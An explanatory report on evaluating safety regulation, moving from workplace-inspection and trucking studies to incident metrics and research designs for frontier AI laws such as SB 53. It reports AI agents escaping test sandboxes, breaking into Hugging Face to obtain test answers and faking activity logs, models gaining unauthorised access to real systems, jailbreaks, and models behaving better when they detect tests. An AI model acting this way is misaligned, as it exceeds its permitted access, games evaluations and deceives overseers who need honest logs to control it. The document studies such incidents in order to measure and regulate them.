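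After the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate took effect, the worst violations of the limits on working hours fell by about 36%, and by more than 50% once enforcement became strict, according to MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* But accidents at the most affected carriers did not fall, and accidents among small carriers rose relative to large ones (University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*). Unsafe driving also increased, perhaps because drivers who could no longer hide extra hours hurried to cover more miles within the limits. An official who tracked only hours violations would have called the mandate a clear success. However, the data cover only 20 months, and the comparison group of eight large carriers may not show what small carriers would have done without the mandate.

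### Staggered start dates

If a rule starts in different places at different times, the places where it hasn't started yet can serve as the comparison group. A recession or a new technology is unlikely to reach each place just as the rule starts there.

Analysts can misjudge a rule's effect if they compare new adopters with places where the rule is already working. Suppose Region A adopts a rule, and its near misses fall from 100 to 90 in the first year and to 80 in the second. Region B adopts the rule in the second year, and its near misses fall from 100 to 90. Both regions improved by ten in the second year, so comparing them would suggest that the rule did nothing in Region B. To avoid this error, analysts should compare each place only with those that have not yet adopted the rule.

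### Thresholds

Many rules apply only to firms above a certain size. If a rule covers firms with at least 50 workers, researchers can compare firms that have 50 to 54 workers to firms that have 45 to 49. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. It fails if many firms stop hiring at 49 to avoid the rule, and it estimates the effect only for firms near the threshold.

The threshold can also be the size of a fine. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) studied how these press releases affected other workplaces within 5 km and in the same sector. It compared workplaces near a firm fined just above the threshold with those near one fined just below it.

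The offices did not follow the policy strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Workplaces near firms above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than those near firms below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per press release, a fall of 73%. This estimate is valid only if a fine just above the threshold affects neighbouring workplaces solely through the press release.

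Several checks support this result:

- OSHA had not made the threshold public, and fines did not bunch on either side of it.
- False thresholds at other amounts showed no effect.
- Workplaces in other sectors did not change.
- Before 2009, crossing $40,000 reduced nearby violations in the two regions that already used that threshold, but not elsewhere.

The evidence on accidents is less reliable. In the 2017 draft, inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers were 47% less common near firms above the threshold (p = 0.04). If press releases caused all of that difference, the same division by 0.26 would mean that each one prevented about 180% of such accidents, which is impossible. The data are consistent with any reduction from 2% to 92%, so the true effect could be much smaller.

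A draft of Johnson (2020), *Regulation by Shaming*, equated one press release with at least 40 inspections, and the published version raised the figure to 210. The estimated fall in violations stayed at 73%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), so the comparison with inspections must depend heavily on other assumptions. Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong.

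### Inspections by lottery

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so regression to the mean can make their visits look effective. Random selection avoids this problem. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected.

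| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The first two intervals are percentages converted from the paper's logarithmic figures. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no sign that inspections damaged businesses, though the interval for sales includes a substantial loss.

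The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often make employers keep more complete logs, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries, as Levine (2012) explained to Congress. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

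The California study was not quite a randomised trial because the researchers did not know which workplaces had entered the lottery and lost. For comparison, they chose similar uninspected workplaces from the same industry and region. The Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as "moderate", although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

Between 2001 and 2010, federal OSHA used software to randomly choose which of the workplaces with high injury rates each office should inspect. The workplaces not chosen are also known, so the two groups can be compared. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, over four years, selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work (p = 0.07). But OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected workplaces in that time, and also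 inspected 24% of the others. Selection therefore raised the chance of inspection by about 56 percentage points, so the effect of an actual inspection was roughly a 5% reduction (3% / 0.56).

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect from the same lottery, a 9% fall in serious injuries over five years. The 3% figure deserves more weight than its p-value alone would justify, because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance and could not choose a method that gave a better result.

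Under the same programme, OSHA listed workplaces for inspection only if their injury rates reached a threshold. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces on either side of the threshold and found that each inspection reduced injuries by about 22%, but only for the following year and for workplaces near the threshold. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, also found fewer injuries in the first year, but no effect in later years.

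All these studies measure the effect of an extra inspection when the safety rules are already in force, not the benefit of rules that firms would follow without an inspection.

### Anticipation, spillover and simultaneous reforms

Firms may change their behavior before a rule or penalty applies to them. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the owners of 46 power plants over emissions. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov found in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* that plants at greater risk of being sued had already cut their emissions. Suppose a rule reduces near misses from 100 to 85 while firms prepare for it, and to 70 once it is in force. An analyst who starts counting just before the rule takes effect will report a fall of 18% instead of 30%. Starting the "before" period earlier, ideally before the government announces the rule, reduces this bias.

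A rule can also change safety in the comparison group. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (2017), Johnson, Levine and Toffel found that a federal inspection at one workplace reduced serious injuries by 2.2% at other sites of the same company. They detected no effect on other companies nearby. A study that uses the company's other sites as its comparison group will underestimate the benefit of inspections. If a rule pushes dangerous work onto firms it doesn't cover, using those firms for comparison will overstate the rule's benefit.

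A comparison group can't correct for another reform that affects one group more than the other. Environmental rules were also changing when utilities sold their reactors, and Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, found that both the sales and, indirectly, the rule changes affected reactor output.

### Events that a rule should not affect

When a rule covers every firm, researchers can compare the events it targets with events it should not affect. Suppose a rule on overfilled tanks comes with a campaign to encourage reporting. Reports of overfilled tanks rise from 100 to 105, while reports of leaking pumps, which the rule doesn't cover, rise from 100 to 150. If the campaign affected both kinds of report equally, the rate ratio is 1.05 divided by 1.50, or 0.70, which means the rule prevented 30% of overfillings even though reports of them rose.

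The comparison would mislead if the campaign concentrated on tanks, or if managers moved maintenance staff from pumps to tanks and more pumps leaked as a result. There must also be enough comparison events, so fatal plain-line SPADs could not be used after they had fallen to zero.

### From common injuries to rare disasters

The strongest of these designs have mostly measured frequent and fairly modest harms, because random assignment can't make up for a lack of events. In an industry with one disaster a century, a comparison group of half the firms would take more than 9,000 years to have the 47 disasters needed to detect a halving of the disaster rate.

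Researchers could instead randomise inspections and count precursors whose role in a disaster engineers understand. Suppose a reactor has two diesel generators, and a trial shows that extra inspections halve the chance that each one is broken. In the invented score for a loss of outside power, generator failures contributed 2 in a million to the chance of core damage, and feedwater failures contributed another 2 in a million. If the generators always fail together, the total would fall from 4 to 3 in a million, or by 25%. If the generators fail independently, the chance of losing both would fall by three-quarters, and the total would fall to 2.5 in a million, or by 38%.

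The trial would show that fewer generators were broken, but analysts would still need a model to calculate how much the risk fell. If that model left out other routes to core damage that add 4 in a million to the risk, the true reduction would be half what the model calculated, and a bigger trial would not reveal the mistake.

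## What could serve as precursor measures for AI safety rules

To judge an AI safety law using a comparison group, researchers need to count events that happen more often than the disasters the law aims to prevent, are recorded consistently, and could plausibly lead to those disasters. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on *frontier models* (general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations), defines these disasters as single incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage.

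### Three routes to disaster

Laws like SB 53 mainly address large-scale misuse, loss of control and theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The table outlines one plausible route to each and shows who could observe each step.

| Step | Large-scale misuse | Loss of control | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user gets past the model's safeguards (company logs, outside tests) | A model takes an action nobody authorised (company logs) | An intruder enters the developer's network (security logs) |
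| 2 | The model gives dangerous help that is hard to find elsewhere (company logs, if someone reviews them) | Staff don't notice in time (visible only afterwards) | The intruder copies the weights (network records) |
| 3 | The user prepares an attack (rarely visible) | The model breaks into other organisations' computers (victims' logs) | Someone removes the safeguards and runs the copy (rarely visible) |
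| 4 | The attack causes mass harm | The model causes mass harm before anyone stops it | The copy helps to cause mass harm |

Most of the observable steps come early, and the developer holds most of the records.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI took the first three steps of the middle route. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

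This was clearly a precursor, but it is debatable whether it was a near miss. The attack targeted test answers, and nobody has shown that one more failure would have led to mass harm. It is also unclear whether to include it in a raw count as one event or 700.

### What companies must report

SB 53 requires developers to report *critical safety incidents*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's four categories:

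- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

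As Arnold and Llerena point out, the first three require actual harm, so a thief could copy the weights of the world's most capable model without creating a reportable incident if nobody was hurt. They thought the Hugging Face attack was arguably not reportable either, and a California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The state's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope and told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

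New York's legislature first passed a bill that came much closer to a list of precursors. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill covered theft of model weights, critical failures of controls, and models acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version, the RAISE Act, uses California's definition.

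| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Serious incident, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | "Without undue delay" |
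| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First official summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | No date set |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both also exempt the reports from public-records laws (for the RAISE Act, see New York State Senate, 2026, *Section 1422*), so the public will have to rely on anonymised yearly summaries. Neither state has published one yet, and New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

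The European record may turn out to be the most useful. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of model weights, and between two and 15 days to report other serious incidents. But these reports are confidential too. The Commission says its AI Office has received information from companies and held compliance talks with them, but outsiders can't tell from this how many incidents there were.

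California may widen its definition of a reportable incident. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends more incident reporting after "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A wider definition would produce better data, but the new counts would not be directly comparable with the old ones. If the old definition produced no reports, officials will have no earlier figures to rescale.

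### What companies and others disclose

The best-known public source is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile largely from news stories. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly tripled between late 2023 and late 2024, so incidents per user may have fallen by about half. But one product's user count is a crude measure of exposure, and journalists' interest in AI was also changing. News stories also miss most events inside a developer's own systems.

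Companies have voluntarily disclosed some of those events. In July 2026 Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. It had reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A later search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents (The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

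Anthropic published both its incident count and the number of transcripts it searched, which companies rarely do, so a rate can be calculated. But the rate depends on which transcripts count as exposure. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. If all four were among the 141,000 that Anthropic reviewed first, the rate in that group was about one in 35,000, some 3,400 times higher. The higher rate is more relevant to the risk in hacking tests, and the lower one is more relevant to ordinary use.

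Meta has reported similar incidents, but voluntary disclosure can leave out important events. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

Companies also decide how much outsiders may investigate. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, examine the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to 18 days of activity from 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their findings are valuable, but nobody can use them to judge whether OpenAI is getting better at catching such events.

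Official testers provide a more independent source. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time its experts needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The increase is encouraging, but a few hours of work would not deter a committed group.

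### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Regulators have collected incident data on self-driving cars for longer than on any other AI system. In 2014, California adopted rules that required companies testing these cars to report the miles driven and any *disengagements*, in which the technology fails or a test driver has to take over for safety. The reports covered only testing on public roads, so they left out the miles that robotaxis drove in commercial service.

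Disengagements per mile was a poor measure of safety. A company could improve its rate by testing on easy roads, or by telling drivers to intervene less, which is dangerous. Companies also interpreted the definition of a disengagement differently. In 2018 Apple reported about one disengagement per mile, but only one in about 2,000 miles when it counted only those it considered important. Waymo reported one in about 11,000 miles. Some of the difference between the companies was real, but readers can't tell from the reports how much.

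The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, counts crashes instead. Its 2021 order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Crashes are closer to the harm that matters and harder to exclude through a narrow definition. But the order does not require companies to report mileage, so a growing fleet will tend to have more reported crashes even if each car becomes safer.

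The chance that a crash gets reported also differs between manufacturers. In roughly the first ten months of data, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Many Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA therefore warned against using the counts to rank companies.

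In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, including driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle had to be towed. The change reduced paperwork, but an analyst who compares total counts before and after it could mistake a drop caused by the narrower definition for an improvement in safety.

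Even compulsory reporting can't guarantee a full account. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had just been struck by another car and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

Crash reports are much more useful when researchers also know how many miles the cars drove. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than American drivers, a figure that follows from the rule of three. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, had data on only 56.7 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance at the national average rate. By counting less severe crashes, the researchers still estimated that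 Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

Frontier AI has no obvious measure of exposure equivalent to miles driven in road safety. Transcripts are a poor unit because one may contain a one-line question and another a day of unsupervised programming, which gives a model far more opportunity to do something unauthorised. Hours of autonomous work, grouped by what the model has permission to do, would be a better unit.

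### Comparing the candidates

Five measures seem practical enough to consider. The ratings below are judgements, and could change if companies published more data.

| Indicator | Link to disaster | Completeness | Exposure data | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per hour of autonomous work | Strong for loss of control | Moderate, depends on monitoring | Held by companies, seldom published | Moderate |
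| Security intrusions | Strong for theft, if intruders get near the weights | Poor, since skilled intruders hide | Poor, since nobody knows the number of attempts | Easy |
| Safeguard failures found by outside testers | Moderate for misuse | Good within the tests, poor for real use | Good, since testers can record their hours | Moderate |
| Time to detect and stop an incident | Strong for loss of control and theft | Poor, since undetected incidents have no time | Not needed for an average time | Easy |
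| Late or missing safety tests | Weak | Good, if the schedule is public | Good, since the number of tests due is known | Easy |

*Unauthorised actions* are the closest equivalent to trains passing red signals. Companies can lower the count simply by giving models broader permissions. A low percentage can also amount to many cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic document about its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. In a billion responses, that could mean up to 100,000 cases.

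A raw count of *security intrusions* would mix trivial break-ins with near-thefts of model weights. Hired testers could provide a better measure by trying to steal the weights under agreed rules. Regulators would then know the number of attempts and could track the share that succeeded.

*Time to detect and stop* has two parts, which companies should report separately. A company that can shut a model down within seconds still has to notice the problem first. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the summer intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

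Better monitoring can also make the average detection time look worse. Suppose a company finds ten incidents, each after one day. It then buys a better scanner and discovers five more that had gone unnoticed for 60 days. The average rises from one day to almost 21, although the company now knows about more incidents. Grouping incidents by when they began, and auditing random samples for missed ones, would reduce this problem.

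Outsiders can already count some *missing safety tests*, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. But each company writes its own safety framework and may change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company about to miss a test could remove it from the schedule. A company could also run every test on time but do it poorly, which a count of missing tests would not show.

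The best measures to start with are probably unauthorised actions, checked by random audits, and the hours that outside testers need to defeat safeguards. They cover different routes to disaster, though neither would show much about theft. A company would find it hard to improve both figures without making its systems safer.

### How likely is a precursor to become a disaster?

A risk-weighted indicator requires an estimate of the conditional disaster probability. Reactor analysts calculate theirs from the failure rates of pumps and generators, which engineers can test. AI researchers have no agreed model for making this estimate, though some have begun to adapt the nuclear method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) guides assessors through a system's capabilities and the ways each could lead to harm in society, and asks them to estimate the likelihood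 and severity of each path.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) produced more detailed estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each of which estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how these quantities would change as AI systems scored higher on hacking tests. The researchers then combined the estimates by simulation.

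This makes assumptions visible, so critics can challenge them one at a time, but errors in the estimates multiply. If each of four estimates is three times too high, their product is 81 times too high. That is within the range of error that Cottrell allowed for the first reactor precursor study, even though that study drew on more than 400 reactor-years of operation. The cyber models start from test scores instead of incidents, so they can't be used to measure how close the Hugging Face attack came to a disaster.

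Until better risk models exist, regulators could sort incidents into bands using features that make escalation more likely, such as whether the model reached another organisation's systems, whether it hid what it was doing, and whether several agents worked together. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did all three, and some faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic says that each of its incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to conceal its actions. The Hugging Face attack would go in a higher band, even though nobody can estimate how likely any of these incidents was to escalate.

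Faked logs are also a problem for measurement. Radar records were a good check on near misses around airports partly because pilots couldn't edit them. An AI developer would need to keep logs where its models can't alter them.

### Systems that change within months

Even a good estimate of how likely an escape is to end in disaster would soon go out of date, because an escape that may be harmless with a weak model could be dangerous with its successor. If a rule halves the number of escapes but each one becomes three times as likely to end in disaster, the risk rises by 50%.

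Low statistical power makes this harder. Suppose the industry has 40 comparable incidents a year. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 14 months of data from before the rule and another 14 from after it, and companies may replace their leading models more than once in that time. Collecting data for longer would make the comparison more precise, but the systems being compared would be less alike.

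AI evaluators could give old and new models the same tasks in the same sandbox, much as EUROCONTROL did with collision-avoidance software. They would have to keep the tasks secret, or developers could train models to pass them. Companies would also have to keep their old models available.

### Models that recognise tests

A fixed test works only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. A model that detects signs of testing may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes good results hard to interpret.

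Suppose a model never takes a dangerous action when it detects a test, and takes one 5% of the time otherwise. If it detects half of all tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.5%. If the next version detects 90% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.5%. A law that took effect between the two versions would seem to have cut dangerous actions by 80%, even if both versions behave the same way in real use.

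Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and a model that believes this may take actions it would otherwise avoid. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction to test results, because the results may be either too good or too bad.

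Evaluators could publish, beside each result, how often the model showed suspicion that it was being tested, and avoid comparing models whose rates differ greatly. Records of real use are another check, since users have no reason to stage a test. But monitoring may also become less reliable. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could get worse as systems become more capable.

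### Does aviation's approach transfer?

Sean McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database partly on aviation. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), he argued that mature industries record their failures to avoid repeating them, and that AI developers had no such shared record. Arnold and Llerena add that reports can help settle disagreements about how dangerous AI is, and want companies to report unexpected events and security failures before anyone is hurt. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws.

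Some doubt that methods from stable industries will work on general-purpose AI. The engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that a safety assessment needs a defined operating environment, which general-purpose models lack. An airliner flies between airports under known rules, whereas the same AI model may answer homework questions and run a company's servers. The National Academy of Engineering committee similarly worried about defining reportable precursors in any immature technology.

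Both sides are largely right, because they have different uses of reports in mind. A single report can be valuable without a stable definition or a known amount of exposure. If the United crew's 1974 report had reached other airlines, it might have prevented the crash of TWA Flight 514. An AI company that learns how another's sandbox failed can check its own the same day. Judging a law by the trend in reports requires both, so the sceptics' objections apply fully there. AI regulators have good reason to copy aviation's reporting schemes now, but they should not expect the totals to show whether their laws are working.

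## Research designs for crediting a change to a particular AI law

Even a reliable fall in AI incidents would not show which law had caused it, or whether any law had. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they fall under several laws at once. The California, New York and Illinois laws share a template, with nearly identical definitions and thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. If a company adds a safeguard to satisfy California, its users in Texas get it too, so Texas can't serve as a comparison group.

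Developers had also adopted many of the required practices before any law applied to them. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a company will test and control dangerous models (passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers published one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Finding that every large developer had a framework in 2026 would therefore be little evidence that SB 53 had an effect.

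Other pressures grew in the same months. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. In November, California's attorney general sued the company over its safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). If incidents fall in 2027, the attack, the pause and the lawsuit could each explain the fall as well as any statute. If the summer of 2026 was unusually bad, incidents would probably fall somewhat anyway.

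### Where the laws differ

Regulators can already enforce California's SB 53 and the EU's obligations. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but developers' duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm wrote in summer 2026 that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but it thought the audit requirement might make Illinois's law more vulnerable to a challenge.

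These dates and thresholds leave a few comparisons that researchers could use.

| Difference | Comparison | Outcome | Likeliest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 starts in January 2026 | Same developers, before and after | Share of published commitments kept | Developers prepared early |
| New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027; California allows 15 days | Reports to California, before and after | Days from discovery to report | Too few reports |
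| Illinois audits start in 2028 | Developers that qualify later | Share of commitments kept | Voluntary audits before the start date |
| Some companies signed the EU code | Signatories and others | Content of frameworks | Companies choose whether to sign |
| Extra duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Developers just above and just below | Published risk assessments | Growing firms differ in other ways |
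| State laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models just above and just below | Safety tests before release | Developers choose the size of a training run |
| New York's law does not protect whistleblowers | Staff of one company in different states | Concerns raised per 100 staff | Companies offer one channel to everyone |

The whistleblower comparison can, unusually, be made within a single company. California protects staff who report catastrophic risks, Connecticut has done so since October 2026, and Illinois will from January 2027. A company's safety staff in New York could serve as a comparison group for their colleagues in those states, if enough of them work in New York.

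The revenue threshold is similar to the size thresholds economists have used to study workplaces, but those studies had thousands of firms. Perhaps one or two AI developers a year will cross $500 million in revenue, and those that do are probably also gaining users and releasing stronger models. New York's original law defined large developers by computing power. The state then switched to California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, so researchers lost a chance to study developers that only one of the two states treated as large.

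The EU comparison is also weak. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose, reports that none of the companies it assessed from outside Europe and the United States had signed the code, so comparing signatories with non-signatories would partly compare Western developers with others.

New laws may spoil some of these comparisons before researchers can use them. In November 2026 the Governor of California recommended mandatory safety standards, continuous third-party oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns. California has also passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. If California requires third-party oversight before 2028, researchers will not be able to separate its effect from that of Illinois's audits.

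### What studies have found so far

Researchers have so far studied documents more than incidents. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether a reader could learn of each important change from the company's own account of the revision. For 252 of 392 changes (64%), the account left out the change or mentioned only its general area. The share was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five since.

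The increase does not show that the law backfired. Even if all 392 changes were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 17% of the time. The two groups also contain different companies, with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind in both. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu draws no causal conclusion. Language models did much of the coding, and nobody except Zhu checked it independently, though other models gave broadly similar totals.

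SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list every altered commitment, so Zhu's measure doesn't show whether a company complied with the law. It would be a good outcome measure if a legislature adopted Zhu's proposal to require such a list. Zhu also found no published account of any kind for xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes by Zhu's definition. This finding bears on the existing duty to justify changes, but it doesn't prove a violation by itself because the law doesn't define a material modification.

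The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, checked whether OpenAI had followed the framework it published in May (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The watchdog found no tiers for three releases between June and September, and alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under a different internal framework, which according to the Midas Project doesn't cover loss of control.

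An outside group had to raise the issue because SB 53 has no routine check on compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

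Evidence on the European law is similarly thin. The 2025 transparency index concluded that the EU code had come too late to affect how much companies disclosed that year, but found signs that it had changed what they disclosed. (One of the index's leaders had helped write the code.) *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 model descriptions on Hugging Face that mention the EU's AI Act. In 1,128 of them, the mention was a short statement about who was responsible for compliance, not how anyone achieved it. Publishers can comply without naming the Act, so these counts do not measure compliance. A single user raised most of the alleged violations in the site's discussions, so a trend in those complaints would mainly reflect that user's activity.

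### How long it would take to count incidents

Suppose again that the industry has 40 comparable incidents a year and that a law prevents 30% of them. By the usual sample-size formula, a regulator would need about 150 incidents from before the law to detect the change reliably, so it would have to count incidents for nearly four years before the law and nearly four years after. For SB 53, the count would have to begin in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and would end in late 2029.

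Those figures assume that incidents are independent, but Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's within days of its announcement. If incidents came in pairs, the regulator would need more than seven years on each side. Adding a comparison group would take even longer. If half the 40 incidents happened at developers outside the law, each group would need about 270 incidents beforehand, which would take nearly 14 years.

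AI use and capability would change by far more than 30% over such periods. The invented figures below all fall within a single year and add one change at a time.

| | Incidents a year | Change in count | Change per hour of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 40 | – | – |
| The law prevents 30% | 28 | −30% | −30% |
| Use also doubles | 56 | +40% | −30% |
| New models are also 1.5 times as likely to cause an incident each hour | 84 | +110% | +5% |

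Dividing by hours of use recovers the law's effect when only use has changed, but not when the models have changed too. In the last row, an effective law appears to have made matters slightly worse. A law with no effect would also appear to work if developers would have made their next models better behaved anyway.

The reported hours of use have to be accurate. If use rose by 40% but companies reported that it had doubled, incidents per hour would seem to fall by 30% even though the true rate had not changed. A stronger model can also do more damage in an hour than a weaker one with the same permissions.

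### Designs that need fewer incidents

Evaluators can hold the model constant by testing it under old and new safeguards. In this invented example, a company runs two models in a sandbox and counts how often they break out.

| Breakouts per 1,000 runs | Safeguards from before the law | Safeguards from after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 12 |
| New model | 50 | 30 |

In each row, the new safeguards prevent 40% of breakouts, even though breakouts rise from 20 to 30 between the old model under the old safeguards and the new model under the new ones. About 4,000 runs of the old model under each set of safeguards would be enough to detect the difference, and a company could do them in days. As in other tests, models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The test also does not show why the company changed its safeguards.

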